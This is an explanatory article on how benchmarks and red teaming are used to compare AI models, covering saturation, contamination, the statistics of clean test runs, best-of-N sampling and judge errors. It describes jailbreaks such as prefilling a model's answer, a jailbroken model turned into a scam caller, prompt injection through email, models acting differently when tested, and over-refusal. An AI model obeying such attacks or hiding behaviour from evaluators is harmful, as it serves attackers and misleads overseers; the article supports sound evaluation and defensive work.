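# Using red teaming alongside benchmarks to choose and improve AI models

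## Benchmarks, red teaming and the choice of a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people who build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) use to compare models. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model or system misbehave. The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when the researchers asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer. A benchmark made up of direct requests would have given the model a nearly perfect safety score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce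 text of its own. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it is offered as an open-weight model, meaning that outsiders can download the trained model and run it themselves.

### How a benchmark ranks models, and how the ranking goes wrong

To rank models, an evaluator gives them all the same items, scores every answer by the same rule and sorts the models by their average scores. The rule may be an answer key, or a program that runs the code a model has written. Open-ended answers need a judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Most evaluators then report a single figure, the share of items a model got right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes how well a model does on these particular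 items from how well it would do on the much larger pool of questions like them. Someone choosing a model cares about the pool, but even a clear difference between two models on the items may not be enough evidence to tell which would do better on the pool.

Benchmarks also become less useful when they saturate, meaning that the top models all score near the maximum and their order stops meaning much. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation on 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. They call the result R and define a saturation index as exp(−R²), which is near 1 when chance could explain the gap and near 0 when it could not. They calculate the standard error as if a test of n items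 had only √n. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 10,000 items, they count only 100 items, so the standard error is about 3.4 points and R is about 0.6. The index is then about 0.70, just enough for the band they label high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation.

The result depends heavily on using the square root of the number of items. Counting all 10,000 items shrinks the standard error to a third of a point, and the same benchmark then counts as not saturated. The authors chose the square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. When they tried the full count, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The "nearly half" figure is therefore less certain than the finding about which benchmarks are most saturated. Older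 benchmarks and those with fewer items tend to be more saturated. Saturation may simply mean that the leading models have mastered the task, but a buyer can't use a saturated benchmark to choose between them.

Developers often stop reporting results on older tests once leading models score highly on them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. A missing score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is weak, though developers can also leave out unflattering scores.

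Contamination is a different fault, in which test items leak into the training data and the model can then recall answers it might not have been able to work out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. Software that collects web pages for training picks up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. Practice questions used for later tuning may resemble the test too closely. Some developers add test items to the training data on purpose.

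*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of test questions leaking into training data. The researchers tested four base models, which have been through the main training on text but not the later tuning that makes an assistant. They showed each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in order, with the correct answers and, in one case, a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers then recalculated every average with the leaked items marked wrong.

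| Base model | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the correction, ERNIE drops from first to last of the four models. Its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, but 3.66 is not a reliable measure of its programming ability. The correction is harsh, because a model might have been able to solve some of the leaked problems without having seen them. The true order of the four is unknown, but ERNIE's original first place is no longer a reason to choose it.

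Scores can also mislead without any leak, when a developer tunes a model towards a benchmark's style of task. The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 software tasks from a known benchmark and then on altered versions of them, and its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

The standard remedy is a held-out test, whose items and attack types nobody used to train or tune the model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that in July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation programme that keeps its test data away from the models beforehand. Keeping the data secret makes it harder for models to recall the answers, but it may do little to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, although they examined only four private ones.

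### Red teaming and its origins

The term "red teaming" comes from American war games, in which a "blue team" played against an enemy "red team". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the practice spread to computer security, where skilled hackers imitate an attacker and try to get into a particular network or building. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first worked on ordinary security flaws and attacks on older kinds of machine learning.

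Language models became a target of red teaming in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one model write test questions for a chatbot and a second program flag offensive replies, and they collected tens of thousands of these replies. This was an early case of automated red teaming, in which software writes, sends and scores the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published the same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowd workers to provoke their models and released nearly 39,000 of the attempts.

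Much of the work since then has focused on jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop the model, or the system around it, from giving harmful help. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The short text that FAR.AI used against Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that description.

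The meaning of "red teaming" has broadened as the term has spread. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors (2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature. They concluded that red teaming had become a "big-tent idea", and that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Their criticism is fair, because "we red-teamed the model" conveys very little without a threat model, which is a description of who the attackers are, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have.

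### A rate on known items, or a failure nobody has listed

A benchmark estimates how often a model does something on items written in advance, while a red team looks for failures that nobody has listed. A pilot study by NIST (2025) used both on the same applications, including a chatbot that had to discuss television series without revealing spoilers. NIST sent the chatbot prepared questions, such as who a certain character's love interests are. This is a static test, because the prompts are written before anyone sees the model under test. The red-teamers tried to get spoilers out of the chatbot or to make it withhold harmless information, and they could change their approach after every reply, which made their test adaptive. Their second goal covers over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

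NIST's example results show that red teaming is not always a harder test than a few well-chosen ordinary questions. Annotators scored risk on a ten-point scale, where higher is worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.52 under red teaming, while a meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.74 under red teaming. The meal planner's fixed prompts included plain requests for a cookout menu that would suit someone with a nut allergy or coeliac disease.

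Red-teamers pick inputs they expect to cause failures, so their failure count does not show how often ordinary users will meet one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red teaming as adversarial "rather than population-representative". The usual summary figure, the attack success rate, is the share of either attack goals or attempts that the judge counts as successes. If testers make a hundred attempts at each of ten goals and succeed exactly once per goal, the rate is 100% or 1%, depending on the definition. A test run in which no one observed a failure is weaker evidence than it looks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against taking it as a sign of low risk.

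Many tests fall between benchmarks and red teaming, and the most common is a benchmark built from past attacks. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe several in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, including AdvBench, a list of 500 adversarial strings from 2023. Anyone can run such a list against every candidate model and rank the results. This can be useful. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model, which a list of old attacks would have shown before release. However, a developer can train a model against a public list until it refuses everything on it, so safety scores can be contaminated just as other benchmark scores can.

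Other hybrids of benchmarking and red teaming keep searching for new failures. The maintainers of Dynabench refresh their benchmark with new items so that models have no fixed target. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak, so buyers can use red-team results to compare models as they would with a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated methods blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. That is true of the tools, but the question to ask of any test is whether someone was still free to try something new when it ran.

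### Microsoft's case for keeping them apart

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from testing more than 100 Microsoft products, including that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". They give two reasons. First, new abilities bring harms that no one has defined yet, and a safety benchmark can only measure harms that its designers already had in mind. To illustrate the risk from persuasion, the team built a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam by jailbreaking a leading language model into accepting a scammer's aims and connecting it to speech software. Second, the harm a model can do depends on how it is used. The same model can help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and a mistake in the records does far more damage, so no single set of benchmarks can show whether a product is safe.

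Benchmarks are still useful alongside red teaming because they make it easy to compare many models on common data. Red teaming takes far more human effort, and its findings can be used in new benchmarks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues support their argument with case studies from their own team's operations. They do not run a safety benchmark and a red team on the same product and count what each finds. Their point about context is also less decisive than it sounds, because a hospital can write a benchmark based on the kind of records it keeps. But it cannot write test items for a failure nobody has thought of. That part of the argument holds even without a count of findings, and it makes the distinction largely one of timing. Red teaming is needed until somebody has named a harm, after which a benchmark can track it with less effort.

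### Who is choosing, and what they are testing

How useful benchmarks and red teaming are depends on the decision. During training, a developer has many checkpoints, or versions of the model saved along the way, and must pick one to carry forward. Benchmarks suit this choice because a team can run them on every checkpoint, which would rarely be practical with human attackers. At release, the developer usually has one candidate left and must decide whether to release it and what to fix first. For that decision, a single serious failure can matter more than a good average score.

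A buyer chooses among finished models and mostly has to take them as they are. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but those tests may have little to do with the buyer's use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to settle their purpose before they pick a test. For example, a company screening job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, or about filtering out unqualified ones, and those aims can favour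 different models. The network treats red teaming as a separate method and suggests using several kinds of test in layers.

Buyers and developers also need to know whether a result describes a bare model or a whole system. A bare model takes in text and produces text, while a system adds filters, instructions, databases and tools, and often permission to act. CSET found that most red-teaming exercises cover the model alone. This can mislead in either direction, because a filter may block an attack that works on the bare model, or the system may have a vulnerability that the model alone does not. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant may follow them and pass on a malicious link. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads divert it from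 its user's task. In another product, which processed video, the vulnerability was in an outdated software component, and no test of the model would have found it.

A company that rents a model through a finished product should test the product itself. Whoever runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro decides which filters to put around it, and a buyer who adds none relies only on the model's refusal training.

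## What a test result proves and when two models' results can be compared

Suppose a developer sends a new model 520 harmful requests and it refuses every one. The developer wants to know whether the model is safe, and a buyer wants to know whether it is safer than a rival. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. The answer depends mostly on how rare the failures are, and 520 refusals are almost no evidence against very rare ones.

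### The weight of a clean result

The calculation compares two possible values of the model's harm rate, which is the share of such requests that it answers harmfully. For example, a rate of 0.1% might be too high and 0.05% acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result at the high rate divided by its probability at the low rate. The result favours the high rate if the ratio is above 1 and the low rate if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the result doesn't help the developer decide between the two rates.

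The probability that a model with harm rate p gets through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 520 prompts, this is 59.4% at the high rate and 77.1% at the low rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. The developer multiplies the prior odds of the high rate by this ratio. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of the high rate should now be put at about 44%, down from 50%.

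A single harmful answer among the 520 would have had a ratio of 1.54 and raised that chance to about 61%. Kaur measures the weight of a result in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result provides 0.375 bits and a single failure would have provided 0.625, so the failure would have been stronger evidence, though neither is strong.

When failures are more common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is worth 3.78 bits, enough to cut the odds of the high rate to about a fourteenth, while one failure is worth 2.77 bits. At these rates, one failure also favours the low rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts. With the low rate still half the high rate, the two results carry equal weight when the high rate is about 0.13%. When the high rate is 0.01%, a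 clean result is worth only 0.038 bits, against 0.963 for one failure.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which two failure rates are compared. Kaur sets the low rate at half the high one because a halving is the most commonly claimed improvement in safety reports, but two rates that close are hard to tell apart. If the developer compares 1% with 0.05% instead, the same 520 refusals give a likelihood ratio of about 0.007, which nearly rules out the higher rate. The refusals are therefore good evidence that the model fails on fewer than one such request in a hundred, but poor evidence that its developer has cut failures from one in a thousand to one in two thousand.

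### How many prompts a claim needs

A clean result also puts a ceiling on the harm rate, with no need for a second hypothesis. The ceiling is the rate p at which n prompts would produce no failures only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small rates, it is close to 3/n, a approximation called the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. With no failures in 520 prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.57%, or one in 174. With none in 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight test suites that Kaur reviewed, the ceiling is 0.14%. A developer who publishes that ceiling gives readers more information than one who reports only that no harmful answers appeared.

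Stronger claims need many more prompts. The table gives Kaur's figures for runs with no failures. The rows about odds compare the harm rate at the top of each column with half that rate.

| What a clean run would achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the high rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
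| Cut the odds of the high rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds of the high rate a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row to aim for depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, should want those odds to fall a hundredfold before approving a release. This takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, which is easily feasible, but 92,097 prompts at 0.01%.

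Kaur assumes that nobody could practically run more than 100,000 prompts. If so, no clean benchmark can even halve the odds once the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, and developers would need other kinds of evidence. The 100,000-prompt limit is a guess about budgets, and cheaper testing would raise it. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

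Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. By Kaur's figures, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 0.5% harm rate. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect it 22.6% of the time, and HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, with 400 prompts, would do so 18.7% of the time. A buyer who sees a gap of half a percentage point between two models on tests of this size has little reason to prefer either. These figures treat the two runs as separate samples, and an evaluator who gives both models the same prompts may need fewer if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

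### Similar prompts and unfamiliar users

All of these numbers assume that the prompts are independent, but in real benchmarks they rarely are. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they count as about 153. The correction is approximate, and ρ can't be estimated from a run with no failures, so the evaluator has to take it from an earlier run or assume a cautious value.

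Sampling several responses to each prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to the users who receive them.

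A clean result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real messages. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same gap. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because the collection consists of ordinary use and the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

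### A red-team campaign counts as one trial

The same arithmetic works for red teaming if the evaluator replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the probability that the whole campaign would break an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it would break an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Kaur gives an example in which q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. A failed campaign then has a ratio of about 0.11, which gives 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match it when the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the ratio is 1 and a failed campaign gives no evidence, because the attackers were just as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. Five failed campaigns with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.85 give 2.92 bits in total, less than the single failed campaign in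 the first example.

The same logic applies to successful campaigns. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it breaks 90% of both, a success doesn't change the odds, although it still gives the developer a working attack to study and defend against. A red team that breaks every model it tries can therefore help developers a lot, but it does very little to help a buyer choose a model unless it also records how much effort each one took to break.

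A red-teaming campaign is one trial, however many prompts it uses. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each responding to the model's last answer, those messages are not independent tests. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator, or a different random seed for an automated attack, and carrying nothing over from the first. Even then, the trials may not be fully independent, because two teams that know the same tricks may fail for the same reason.

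The weak point is that q₁ and q₀ are hard to measure. Kaur's values of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrative and don't come from data. To estimate q₁, a developer would have to run the campaign against a reference model known to be unsafe. The result may not carry over to the model under test, especially if that model behaves differently when it detects a test. Estimating q₀ requires a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to find. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

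Kaur also acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. Different assumptions would change the exact percentages, but across the plausible range, a few hundred prompts are enough at a 1% harm rate and far too few at 0.01%. The proof that some rates are out of reach of testing also assumes independent trials. The boundary between rates that testing can and can't reach would move if attackers who adapt can find rare failures much faster than random prompts do. Kaur calls this the most important open question about the result.

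### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Kaur's benchmark calculations use only a pass or a fail for each prompt. But a language model's answers vary between tries, so a prompt it refuses once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances, which they call elicitation probabilities, to predict failures that a small test would probably miss.

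The researchers estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test and keep the ten highest. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line. They fit this line and extend it to rarer prompts. For example, a test of 1,000 prompts shows how the scores grow from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the extended line gives an estimate for the worst prompt among 100,000.

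Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on four Claude models with prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the success probability of the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. For most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers but doesn't count other answers that give the same help. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, they predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of those predictions were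 correct.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same mixture as later prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user messages marked as toxic and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a reply begin with an offensive word. The forecast understated the risk for all eleven models they tested.

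Such errors can occur when the test lacks a rare kind of input. In another of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, but a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. No forecast can account for these attacks if the scores of ordinary prompts carry little information about them. A red team can search for them, though Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can also find failures too rare to occur in practice.

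Sampling enough answers to estimate these probabilities is expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It alters the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more frequent, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the altered one. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a buyer could use it on an open-weight model but not on one that a company offers only as an online service.

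Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. They had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A model's refusal of one wording is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another.

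### One try against the best of 392

A buyer who compares two precise results can still draw the wrong conclusion if the results measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, an evaluator needs a threat model and a rule for what counts as success. Two rates can be compared only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and both estimates are accurate. Comparing rates that estimate incomparable probabilities is like judging one drug by how many patients survive two years and another by how many survive three.

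Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89, and GCG had 0.31. For each request, the experimenters generated one answer with GCG and 392 with Generation Exploitation, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. They then judged the most promising of the 392.

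If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per try and 392 tries, this comes to 98%. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 which method is better. The Microsoft researchers suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, taken from the steps of its own search.

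They then tested how often repeated sampling alone produces a harmful answer. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without a jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes the model's choice of words very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaking methods on the same requests. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who presents a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should show that it succeeds more often than sending the plain request 50 times.

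The 83% also doesn't measure how dangerous the model was, because many of the 160 requests are harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy those requests were supposed to violate. They found that complying with one request would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

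Angell and colleagues found that repetition had the same effect on newer models. They sent 313 plain harmful requests to five small models and compared a single answer, built by choosing the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
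| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe, but after 10,000 tries the gap between them is 47 points. Llama-3.1-8B also looks safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few tries but less safe after about 1,000. Which result a buyer should use depends on the threat model. The single-try result is closer to the experience of someone who asks once. The 10,000-try result is more relevant when an attacker can automate thousands of tries, which is easy with an open-weight model and harder on a service that suspends accounts.

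The formula fails when requests have different success rates, so testing each request once isn't enough to work out the results of repeated tries. Suppose ten requests have an average success rate of 10% per try. If each one succeeds 10% of the time, all ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 tries each. If one always succeeds and the other nine never do, only one will succeed in those 50 tries.

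*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by estimating how the success rates vary across requests, assuming that they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which every try has failed then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries and α is estimated from the data. For example, if that share is 40% after 100 tries and α is 0.3, it will be about 20% after 1,000.

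Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the formula to each request's observed rate, was off by 12.04 points because it gives any request with no success in 100 tries a zero chance of ever succeeding. However, success rates don't always follow a beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack that worked on nearly every try for some requests and rarely or never for many others. No single beta curve could fit that pattern.

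Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request did worse on the first try than a model trained to write attacks. The random changes were ahead by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

Evaluators also disagree about how to combine several jailbreaks into one figure. If three jailbreaks each work on a different third of the requests, the success rate is 100% when an evaluator counts every request that any of them breaks, and 33% when the evaluator reports only the best single jailbreak. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, different studies have used the name "Top-1" for both calculations. The first figure is relevant to an attacker with time to try everything, while the second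 shows how often one widely shared jailbreak could work.

### When the judge creates the difference

Even if two tests use the same requests and number of tries, the judge can make equally safe models look different. Suppose a judge catches a share t of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is a, the reported rate will on average be t × a + f × (1 − a). *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The table shows the error rates the example implies for 100 answers from each model.

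| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Answers judged correctly | 80 | 80 |

A buyer who saw scores of 0.46 for Model A and 0.60 for Model B would choose Model A, although the two are equally safe. The judge misses more of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. Checking its overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, because that accuracy is the same for both models.

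Real judges have reversed rankings in this way. The Microsoft researchers cite an earlier study that scored one jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. A buyer looking for the model that better resisted the jailbreak would have picked Claude Haiku using the first judge's scores and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the second's.

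Trying each request more times makes a false alarm from the judge more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 5% of requests after 50 tries at each, 32% after 392, and nearly 100% after 10,000.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an idea of how common false alarms are. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and kept the answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 of these answers and considered only 1,437 harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the answers, and on average they did only slightly better than a coin flip.

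That finding does not show that judges are no better than chance in general, because the researchers deliberately left out easy cases, such as plain refusals, which make up most of the answers in a typical test. The finding does cast doubt on results that depend on a few flagged answers among thousands. Angell and colleagues used the same judge with an equivalent cut-off, so some of the requests they count as broken after 10,000 tries may be false alarms. However, they sent plain requests, and the answers to these may be easier to judge than the distorted text that some attacks produce.

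An evaluator can correct for these errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate a judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. With t and f as before, the corrected rate is (reported rate − f)/(t − f). This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) for Model A and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) for Model B, both equal to the true rate of 0.5. Because the error rates are estimates, the evaluator should also give a confidence interval.

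The evaluator has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one shared set of error rates by default. In the example above, if the evaluator averages the judge's error rates over the two models and applies the averages to both, the corrected rates are 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

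Published results rarely include enough detail for others to make these corrections. The Microsoft researchers found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and tests.

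## Whether fixed tests and adversarial tests rank models alike

Attacking every candidate model takes more time and skill than running a fixed list of prompts. If both methods put the models in the same order, a buyer could skip the attacks. Researchers often measure this agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means one order doesn't help predict the other.

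### Fresh prompts against an older leaderboard

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) describe a program that writes new test prompts on demand. They used it to test 24 models and compared the results with those on aiXamine, an earlier leaderboard of fixed tests that Deniz and others had built.

To test safety, the program starts from a public database of AI incidents and controversies and from existing collections of red-team prompts. A language model turns this material into harmful requests, including reworded versions with the same aim. Each request must be on topic, the source material must support labelling it harmful, and a judge model must rate its quality highly enough.

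Three small open-weight models then answer the requests that pass. The program makes the next batch harder if they do too well and easier if they do too badly. Eight rounds produced 4,656 candidates, which a larger panel of models also answered. A prompt's power to separate models is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the panel that handles it safely. This peaks at 0.25 when half the panel succeeds and is zero when all or none do. The program selects prompts mainly for this power, but also for difficulty, variety and distance from the old tests. The final safety set has 1,768 prompts, and the 24 models in the ranking had no part in choosing them.

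When the researchers ran the whole process three times, the three safety rankings had an average pairwise τ of about 0.93, so the order depends little on the particular batch of prompts. Every model gets the same prompts, so the benchmark is a static test, though the researchers call it dynamic because the program can always write a new set. A buyer would therefore learn less from it than from a red team about what a persistent attacker could do.

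Some models changed places dramatically, as these examples show:

| Model | Safety score, fixed tests | Rank of 24 | Safe answers, fresh prompts | Rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 1 | 99.3% | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 99.0% | 2 | 86.7% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 7 | 68.0% | 22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.8% | 13 | 51.7% | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 15 | 55.5% | 23 |
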